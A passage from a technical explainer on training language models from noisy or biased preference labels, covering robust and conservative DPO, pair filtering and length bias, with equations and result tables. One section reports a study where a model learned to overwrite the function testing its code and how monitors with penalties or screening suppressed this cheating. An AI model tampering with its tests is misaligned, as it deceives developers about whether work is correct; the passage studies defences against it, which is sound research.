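Solving these gives the robust DPO loss, in which $m$ is now the margin in favour of whichever answer the label prefers:

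$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this loss is 1.33 times the ordinary loss minus 0.33 times the loss with the pair swapped. The gradient weight on each pair is DPO's $\sigma(-m)$ plus a constant, $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The constant makes every update stronger, including updates on flipped pairs, which go in the wrong direction. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that most pairs are labelled correctly, so the average update still goes in the right direction.

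Because of the constant, the push on a pair also never fades, and the corrected loss on a single pair keeps falling as the margin grows, just as it does with a plain negative reward. Flipped copies of similar pairs are supposed to counteract this, but if the model can fit each pair separately, nothing limits the margin. *Provably Robust DPO* avoids this problem in its proofs by limiting the size of the model's parameters. A developer would need some equivalent limit, such as a short training run.

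Correcting for noise also takes more data. According to the paper's bounds, robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels. The next table applies this to the pairs in the thousand-revision example, along with the margin at which ordinary DPO would settle:

| Pairs | Wrong labels | DPO's best margin | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
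| Siblings of unequal quality | 6% | 2.77 | 1.3 times |
| Accepted revision over draft | 14% | 1.79 | 2.0 times |
| Draft over rejected revision | 27% | 0.98 | 4.8 times |
| 40% random flips, for comparison | 40% | 0.41 | 25 times |

In a third of sibling pairs, the two revisions are equally good and the pair carries no information about quality, so about 1.9 times as many pairs are needed. By this rough measure, sibling pairs are about as efficient as pairs in which an accepted revision is preferred to its draft. Both are far more efficient than pairs in which the draft is preferred to a rejected revision.

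Conservative DPO, an older remedy, adds the swapped loss instead of subtracting it:

$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

This loss stops the model from becoming too sure of any single label, since the gradient on a pair reverses once its margin passes $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. But the flipped labels have already shrunk the average margin, and this loss shrinks it further. With 40% flips, the optimal margin falls from 0.41 to 0.08, so the model barely learns the preference.

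### Experiments with flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues tested these losses on film reviews. GPT-2-large, a small older model, continued the openings of reviews from the film site IMDb, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive each continuation was. They trained on 10,000 pairs with clearly different scores, after flipping the labels with probability 0.4. The average score after 1,000 training steps was:

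| Training | Average score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| DPO, 40% flipped | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO, 40% flipped | 0.83 |
| Robust DPO, 40% flipped | 0.99 |

The correction recovered all the performance lost to noise. However, the task was easy, since a review is either positive or not, and ordinary DPO also did fairly well with nearly half of its labels wrong.

They also applied the correction to a separate reward model, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model on that model's scores. The average score was 0.78 with no correction, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.94 with the robust one. A developer who trains a verifier on a noisy filter's verdicts could use the same method.

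Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed a loss called Dr. DPO that doesn't need to know the flip rate:

$$L_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\big].$$

Dr. DPO multiplies DPO's usual weight on each pair by $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$ divided by its average, where $m$ is the pair's margin. With the default $\beta' = 1$, the weight is proportional to $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which is largest when the margin is zero. A pair with a margin of $-3$ gets about a fifth of that maximum, whereas ordinary DPO gives it nearly twice the weight of a pair with zero margin. KTO's weights have a similar shape, so Dr. DPO probably also tends to ignore correct labels that are hard to learn.

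To compare the losses, Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's HH dataset, a collection of dialogues with human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They flipped up to 40% of the training labels and measured how often each model gave the preferred answer in a test pair the higher reward:

| Labels flipped | DPO (%) | Robust DPO (%) | Dr. DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
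| 10% | 62.3 | 62.7 | 65.4 |
| 20% | 61.3 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 60.6 | 62.7 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

DPO's score fell by 1.4 points with the first 10% of flips and by six points as flips rose from 20% to 40%. Dr. DPO did best at every level, but its score still fell by 7.4 points over the whole range, compared with 8.4 for DPO. Most of its advantage was already present with no added noise.

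Wu and colleagues take that as a sign that the original dataset contains label errors, which is plausible. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than 25% of its labels are noisy. If a quarter were originally wrong, the rows of the table correspond to total error rates of about 25% to 45%. Every row would then have more label errors than sibling pairs from a filter with independent mistakes. The test labels are presumably just as noisy, in which case even a perfect model would score only about 75%.

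The results were less clear when GPT-4 judged the written answers. With 40% of the labels flipped, it chose Dr. DPO's answers over the dataset's preferred ones 61.7% of the time, compared with 53.5% for robust DPO and 49.0% for ordinary DPO. But Dr. DPO's win rate with no added flips was only 56.7%. Corrupting the labels is unlikely to have improved the model, so these win rates may be too noisy to rank methods that are close together.

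Gao, Alon and Metzler published an earlier study of preference noise in 2024. According to Im and Li, it found that performance can be highly sensitive to wrong labels and that the effect varies between datasets. Im and Li's own work suggests a reason for the variation. In a simplified setting with one-token answers, they proved that a model can keep its error rate near zero under almost any amount of noise below 50%, provided that it has enough data and that its internal representations of the two kinds of example are compact and well separated. The number of examples needed grows at least as fast as

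$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ measures how tightly the representations cluster. The dependence on $\varepsilon$ is the same as for robust DPO, although Im and Li studied losses with no correction.

They checked this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on statements about two traits, with flip rates from 0% to 50%. The model's representations of the two sides of each trait were 18.3 units apart for willingness to make acausal trades and 5.1 units apart for desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy on the acausal trade trait held up to a higher flip rate, while accuracy on the safety trait soon began to fall almost linearly. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the two sides of both traits more widely and was more robust, while a smaller model was less robust.

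In self-revision, a revision that changes one step of a long answer probably has a representation close to that of the answer it is paired with, so training on light edits may tolerate less noise than training on these datasets. Im and Li suggest measuring the separation between representations before training, and using a noise-robust loss if it is small.

### Learning which pairs to trust

Qu and colleagues trained a small extra network to weight each pair. Its inputs are the difference and the sum of the two answers' DPO rewards. To train it without any clean labels, they translated each prompt into Chinese and back, then rewarded weights that led the model to prefer the same answer under both wordings. The main model was Llama-2-7B. For 800 test prompts, GPT-5.1 compared each method's answers with those of ordinary DPO trained on the same noisy data. The table gives the percentage of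 wins, with ties allowed:

| Dataset and flip rate | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Dr. DPO | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 14.1 | 45.4 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| Summaries, 30% | 11.1 | 53.6 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Summaries, 40% | 11.0 | 52.4 | 49.6 | 61.1 |
| HH, 20% | 18.6 | 44.5 | 60.5 | 65.1 |
| HH, 30% | 14.4 | 49.9 | 60.6 | 74.0 |
| HH, 40% | 13.1 | 41.4 | 39.9 | 40.6 |

The learned weights won most often in every row except the last, where robust DPO won slightly more often. If losses are counted as well as wins, the learned weights come first in that row too, by a very small margin. Conservative DPO lost more often than it won in every row, as expected from the double shrinkage.

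The method stopped helping on HH because the network gave correctly labelled and flipped pairs nearly the same weight. With 40% of the HH labels flipped, the average weights were 0.52 for correctly labelled pairs and 0.50 for flipped pairs, compared with 0.72 and 0.33 when 20% of the summary labels were flipped. Dr. DPO and the learned weights both rely on the model to detect wrong labels, which is harder when so many labels are wrong that the model can't learn the correct preferences.

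The extra network may not be worth adding at moderate noise. Qu and colleagues also weighted each pair by $\sigma(m)$, without a network. This method won 61.5% of comparisons on summaries at 30% noise and 62.6% on HH at 20%, close to the results with learned weights. It did much worse than the learned weights on HH at 30% noise (63.9% against 74.0%) and on summaries at 40% (49.4% against 61.1%).

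### Leaving out the middle scores

A developer can also try to remove wrong labels before training. If a filter gives graded scores, its mistakes probably cluster near the cut-off, so the developer could use two cut-offs and leave out the examples that score between them.

In *ChatGLM-Math*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on its own maths solutions, which a critic model scored by comparing each with a reference answer. Preferred solutions had to score above one threshold, generally 0.7, and rejected solutions below a separate one. For each problem, they paired the two qualifying solutions with the greatest difference in score. They also treated middling scores as less reliable when building the critic. They accepted automatic labels for the best and worst solutions, but had people label a selection of those in between.

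The whole pipeline, which also included fine-tuning on correct solutions, raised the average score on GSM8K and MATH from 52.4 to 61.6. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the gap between thresholds.

Suppose that, among both accepted and rejected revisions, the quarter with scores closest to the cut-off contains half of the filter's mistakes. Leaving a gap around the cut-off by dropping these revisions would reduce the share of bad revisions among the accepted from 14% to 10%, and the share of good ones among the rejected from 27% to 18%. Reversed sibling pairs would fall from 4% to under 2%. But if mistakes are equally common at every score, these shares don't change and the developer loses a quarter of the data for no benefit. The method can't help with a verifier that only passes or fails an answer.

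Light cleaning may not change much. In one 2026 experiment, removing the worst 8% of a model's self-reflections changed accuracy by only 0.3 points.

### Dropping pairs with a weak winner

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) removes pairs whose preferred answer is no longer worth learning from. Before each pass over the data, the model writes a new answer to every prompt. If a reward model scores the new answer above the pair's preferred answer, the method permanently drops the pair.

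The test used Pythia-2.8B on HH prompts, with a mix of 25% original answers and 75% answers from the model itself. GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training. Filtering raised the win rate from 54.3% to 62.8% on helpfulness and from 89.1% to 94.4% on harmlessness.

This experiment varied the quality of the answers, not the accuracy of the labels, so it isn't direct evidence about filter errors. It also checks only the winner. Still, Morimura and colleagues make an argument that applies to false rejects. They say that lowering the probability of a good answer does little harm because the model has many other good answers to give, whereas raising the probability of a bad answer takes probability away from all the good ones. If so, the 27% error rate among rejected revisions is less serious than it looks, and the 14% rate among accepted ones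 deserves more attention. The argument is weaker where good answers closely resemble each other, since lowering the probability of one then tends to lower the rest.

The rule would also remove most pairs in which a draft is preferred to a rejected revision. The draft is an ordinary answer from the same model, so a new answer scores higher about half the time. Even if the model didn't improve, only one draft in six would still be the best after five such comparisons. Losing these pairs may not matter much, since they have the noisiest labels.

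### Retrying the failures

If a filter's mistakes vary randomly from one run to the next, as they may with a judge model that samples its verdicts, the developer can reduce them by judging the rejected revisions again. Judging the 440 rejected revisions a second time, and using only those that fail twice as bad examples, leaves 280 revisions, of which 24 are good. This lowers the share of good revisions among the bad examples from 27% to 9% and takes fewer than half as many judgments as the first pass. It doesn't help with a preference model, which gives a revision the same score each time.

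Retrying the revision is riskier. On the hard prompts of the earlier example, where only 10% of revisions are good, four more attempts would recover 70% of the prompts whose first four revisions were all rejected. But 69% of the accepted revisions would be bad, so a developer who keeps generating until one passes will mostly collect the filter's mistakes. Requiring two independent acceptances would cut the share of bad revisions to 36%, which is still high. Rejections are more reliable labels on these prompts, since 97% of the rejected revisions are bad.

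## What systematic filter errors do to each method

A filter can be right 80% of the time and still make its mistakes in a consistent direction. Take the thousand-revision example again. Suppose that half of the good revisions and half of the bad ones are long, and that the filter favours length:

| | Long | Short | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good revisions accepted | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Bad revisions accepted | 30% | 10% | 20% |

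Length is unrelated to quality here, and the overall rates are the same as before, so a developer who measured only the filter's accuracy wouldn't notice the bias. The training methods differ greatly in how strongly they can pass this bias on to the model.

### How far each method can go

Hard filtering trains the model towards $\mu a/Z$, where $a$ is the chance that the filter accepts a given revision and $Z$ is the overall acceptance rate. Since $a$ can't exceed 1, no answer can become more than $1/Z$ times as likely as it was among the revisions. If the filter accepts 56% of revisions, this limit is a factor of 1.8. The effect in the example is smaller. Long revisions rise from 50% to 56% of the good ones, because the filter accepts nine long ones for every seven short ones.

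The limit is looser on hard prompts, where an acceptance rate of 26% allows a factor of 3.8. It also applies to only one round of training. A developer who repeated the process ten times with the same filter could end up with about twelve good long revisions for every good short one.

Reward-weighted regression multiplies each revision's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so the most it can raise an answer's probability depends on $\beta$ and on the range of the scores. With scores from 0 to 1, an answer can become at most 7.4 times as likely at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$. A bias gets near these limits only if it has a large effect on the score. If length adds 0.1 to a revision's score, the longer of two equally good revisions gets 1.2 times the weight of the other at $\beta = 0.5$ and 2.7 times at $\beta = 0.1$.

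For DPO on sibling pairs, Pan and colleagues' formula for the optimum gives the answer directly. The winners are distributed in proportion to $\mu a$ and the losers in proportion to $\mu(1-a)$, so $\mu$ cancels:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{a(x,y)}{1-a(x,y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Hard filtering multiplies a revision's relative probability by its acceptance rate, while DPO multiplies it by the *odds* of acceptance, raised to the 10th power at the usual $\beta$ of 0.1.

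If a long and a short revision are both good, the filter accepts only the long one with probability $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$ and only the short one with probability $0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$. The long one is therefore the preferred text in about 80% of the pairs where the filter accepts only one. DPO's margin settles at $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$, which at $\beta = 0.1$ shifts the log-probability ratio of the two texts by 13.9 nats. Relative to the short text, the long one becomes about a million times more likely than before training.

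| Method | Factor applied to the odds of long over short | Long share of good revisions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 50% |
| RWR, scores of 0 and 1, $\beta = 0.5$ | 1.2 | 55% |
| Hard filtering, or a "good" label | 1.3 | 56% |
| "Good" label, exaggerated with $w = 2$ | 1.7 | 62% |
| DPO on siblings, $\beta = 0.5$ | 16 | 94% |
| DPO on siblings, $\beta = 0.1$ | 1,000,000 | 99.9999% |

If the longer text always wins, DPO has no finite limit. This can easily happen, because if a preference model adds even 0.01 for length, the longer of two equally good revisions wins every direct comparison. RWR at $\beta = 0.1$ would give the longer revision only 1.1 times the weight of the other. DPO uses only which revision won, so it treats a slight but consistent preference the same as an overwhelming one.

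The same exponent also amplifies the filter's correct judgments in DPO. A good revision gains 30 nats over a bad one of the same length, so a model at DPO's optimum would hardly ever write a bad revision, though it would also hardly ever write a short one. By comparison, 14% of the revisions that hard filtering trains on are bad.

A direct penalty can push good short revisions down instead of up. If each rejection counts $w$ times as much as each acceptance, a good long revision gets an average push of $0.9 - 0.1w$ and a good short one gets $0.7 - 0.3w$. At $w = 7$, the balance that worked best with exact answer checking, the average push is $+0.2$ for the long revision and $-1.4$ for the short one.

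### Pairs that teach only the bias

Random mistakes largely cancel out in sibling pairs of equal quality, but a preference for length doesn't. In the example, 18% of all sibling pairs have equal quality and different lengths, and the longer revision is the preferred one in four out of five of these. The model can learn only about length from these pairs, because the revisions don't differ in quality.

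The few reversed pairs, in which a bad revision beats a good one, show the same bias. When the two revisions differ in length, the bad one is longer nine times out of ten.

More data averages out random filter errors but reinforces systematic ones. Im and Li's proven guarantees cover labels flipped at random and labels that become less certain when two answers are close in quality, and neither kind of noise favours a feature such as length. Robust DPO can make a systematic error worse. If a developer set its flip rate to this filter's 20% error rate, the loss would correct for the short revision's occasional wins as noise, as though the long one should always win.

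### What changes when training stops early

In practice, DPO training stops short of its optimum. In Zhang's run on cleaned data, the average margin ended at 0.377, or 3.8 nats. If all of that margin came from length, the longer text would be 43 times more likely relative to the shorter one, which is far less than a million but still far more than 1.3.

Early stopping is common practice for other reasons. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on an open model family, describes it as important for good preference tuning. The report's models were trained for a single pass, with a search over dataset sizes as well as learning rates. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) teaches a model facts from articles using preference pairs designed to remove stylistic differences, but the method still made the model markedly more verbose. With too much training, the model stated its answer and then repeated a sentence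 until it hit the length cap.

Some of the extra length was useful. The model recalled the relevant article before answering, and it got 443 questions right that both comparison models got wrong, while it got 303 wrong that both of them got right. A filter that favours length may sometimes be selecting for this kind of work.

Training on less data protects less than early stopping does. A difference in length appears in thousands of pairs, while a factual mistake may appear in only one, so a model can learn the length preference from a small part of the dataset. DPO may also concentrate training on the pairs that favour long answers, because their loss is larger. On 1,000 random samples, *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) found a large DPO loss when the preferred answer was longer and a small loss when it was shorter.

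The limit for hard filtering is also idealized, because it assumes that the model matches its training distribution. In the headings experiment of Geng and colleagues, SFT on answers with nine headings raised the model's average from 5.9 headings to 24.6. DPO raised it much further, even though its training answers had only two or three headings.

### Length after SFT and after DPO

Ordinary preference data gives a less tidy picture than the headings experiment. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained on the same answers with SFT and with DPO, and measured how much longer the model's responses became, in characters:

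| Dataset | SFT on winners | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy judge | +156 | +341 |
| Off-policy judge | +12,669 | −158 |
| CLAIR | +6,108 | +966 |
| Stronger Preferred | +1,883 | +597 |

On three of the four datasets, SFT lengthened the answers far more than DPO did, the opposite of what we would expect from the limits above. With CLAIR's minimally revised answers, SFT added 6,108 characters and DPO added 966.

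However, imitation of the winners can't explain the largest increases. The experimenters cut every training answer off at 512 tokens (roughly 2,000 characters of English), yet the SFT models added several times that length. A more likely explanation is that 18 passes over truncated answers taught the model not to stop. DPO would suffer less from this if both answers in a pair lacked an ending. The lengths are also averages over just two checkpoints, chosen for their benchmark scores.

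The on-policy dataset is the closest to sibling revisions. On it, DPO added about twice as much length as SFT, as the theory predicts, but both increases were small.

Other recent measurements of DPO also show a moderate effect. *BA-DPO* (2026) trained on MultiPref, a dataset labelled by people, and found that DPO made answers 96 tokens longer than the reference model's at 0.5 billion parameters and 68 tokens longer at 8 billion. This bias is real but far from the optimum in the table. These results include no SFT run for comparison.

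The evidence suggests that DPO can amplify a consistent difference much more than SFT does, but it doesn't show that DPO usually produces longer answers. The outcome also depends on how the answers end, how long training lasts and how many other differences the pairs contain.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) presents a theory in which such biases originate in the labels. Optimisation can amplify a preference for agreeing with the user, but only if the reward learned from people's choices already contains that preference. In a self-revision pipeline, the filter is therefore the first thing to check.

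### Leaving flagged answers out or penalising them

*Steering RL Training* directly compares these two responses to a rejection. Its experiments used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems, in an environment where a loophole let the model overwrite the function that tested its code. A monitor flagged answers that exploited the loophole. The flagged answers were either dropped from training, as in hard filtering, or given a penalty as large as the reward for a correct solution.

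Penalties suppressed cheating better than screening did. Across monitors of varying accuracy, four screening runs and one penalty run ended with cheating rates above 20%. With a perfect monitor, the cheating rate was 0.9% under screening and about zero under a penalty. One reason may be that screening removed successful cheats but left in correct answers that also tampered with the test function, and the tampering kept growing.

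At the same monitor strength, models trained with penalties solved 2.3 percentage points fewer programming problems than those trained with screening. This is the expected result of penalising good answers by mistake.

In one run, length also let cheating past the filter, because the judge model was less accurate on longer responses and the responses of the model being trained grew much longer than those in the other runs. That model generated new answers throughout training, so it could learn what the judge missed, whereas a model trained on stored revisions can learn only the biases already present in the labels.

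The study's evidence on random errors was mixed. A penalty from a real monitor with 80% accuracy worked better than one from a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy and random errors, but the comparison had only three runs on each side. In later experiments, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*) found instead that simulated monitors with random errors matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

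### Measuring the filter's bias

A developer shouldn't assume that a filter favours long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems, using a language model to rewrite solutions to at least two or three times their length. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each reward model chose the correct solution:

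| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of these, did much better when the correct solution was verbose, while the other four did better when it was concise. Correcting those four for an assumed bias toward long solutions would have increased their bias toward short ones.

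A developer can easily test a self-revision filter with the same kind of rewriting. They lengthen some revisions without changing their content, run both versions through the filter and count how often its decision changes.

Another test is to judge a sample of rejected revisions again by a second method and group the results by length. In the running example, 33% of the short rejected revisions are good, compared with 18% of the long ones. Checking a hundred of each would usually reveal the difference. The same check on accepted revisions would show that 18% of the long ones and 9% of the short ones are bad.

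The second method must not share the filter's bias, so another preference model may be a poor choice. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that a preference model disagreed with the majority of human readers in 39.4% of tests designed to isolate superficial features. Human readers share biases too. *BA-DPO* tried Group-DRO, a method for handling disagreement between groups of annotators, but Group-DRO did not change the length bias because all the annotators had it. Running the code, checking the output against a known answer or having a careful person compare the content would give more independent evidence.

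### Matching the pairs

Once a developer knows which feature the filter favours, the simplest remedy is to train only on pairs whose two revisions match on that feature. In the headings experiment, DPO hardly changed a feature that both answers shared. In the running example, 48% of sibling pairs consist of two long or two short revisions, so matching discards about half the data.

Dropping pairs at random until the longer revision wins exactly half of the unmatched ones removes only about 60% of the bias, though it keeps more of the data, about 80%. It undercorrects because it balances the overall win rate, which understates the bias. The longer revision wins 79% of unmatched pairs when the two revisions are equal in quality, but only 70% overall, because differences in quality decide many of the other pairs.

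Penalising length in the loss keeps all the pairs, but the penalty can easily be too strong. In *BA-DPO*'s experiments, a length penalty called R-DPO removed 77–89% of the added tokens and left the model preferring the shorter answer in pairs where length mattered. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, found that DPO with a length penalty did worse than ordinary DPO, particularly on maths and programming, where a good answer often has to be long.

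Removing length information from the preference signal before DPO may work better than either ordinary or length-controlled DPO. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a higher win rate and better length control with this approach.

Any correction for one feature can shift the bias to another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with a reward model and a length penalty. Compared with training without the penalty, the strongest penalty had these effects:

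| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, an open-ended quiz | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test and the length would have thought the penalty had worked. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score lower. Matched pairs should be safer than a penalty because they don't push the model to write less, but the filter can still choose between two equally long answers by how confident they sound.

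The matching also has to happen within each prompt. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction that cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a pooled set of answers. But within individual prompts, after the correction, the four strongest of the five reward models favoured shorter answers on general questions, and all five favoured longer ones on maths. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking answers that the trained model writes, and tracking confidence and agreement with the user as well as length.

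### Countering a taste for rewriting

If the revision is preferred to its draft in every pair, the data is systematically biased even when the filter is not. Any habit that appears in every revision and no draft is always in the preferred response, so DPO sets no finite limit on how strongly it reinforces that habit. Adding pairs in which the draft is preferred to a rejected revision counters this. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* proposes the same kind of remedy for preference data in general, adding pairs in which the answer without the unwanted feature is preferred.

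In the running example, with 560 revision wins, 440 draft wins and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal shift towards the habits of rewriting falls from infinity to 2.4 nats (a factor of 11). If 90% of revisions were good, the filter would accept 74% of all revisions and the shift would be 10.5 nats, so the developer would need to drop some winning revisions to restore the balance.

These added pairs have the noisiest labels, and they don't correct the filter's bias toward length. In the combined data, long revisions beat their drafts 66% of the time, compared with 46% for short ones. A developer who uses these pairs to balance the tendency to rewrite still has to balance length separately.
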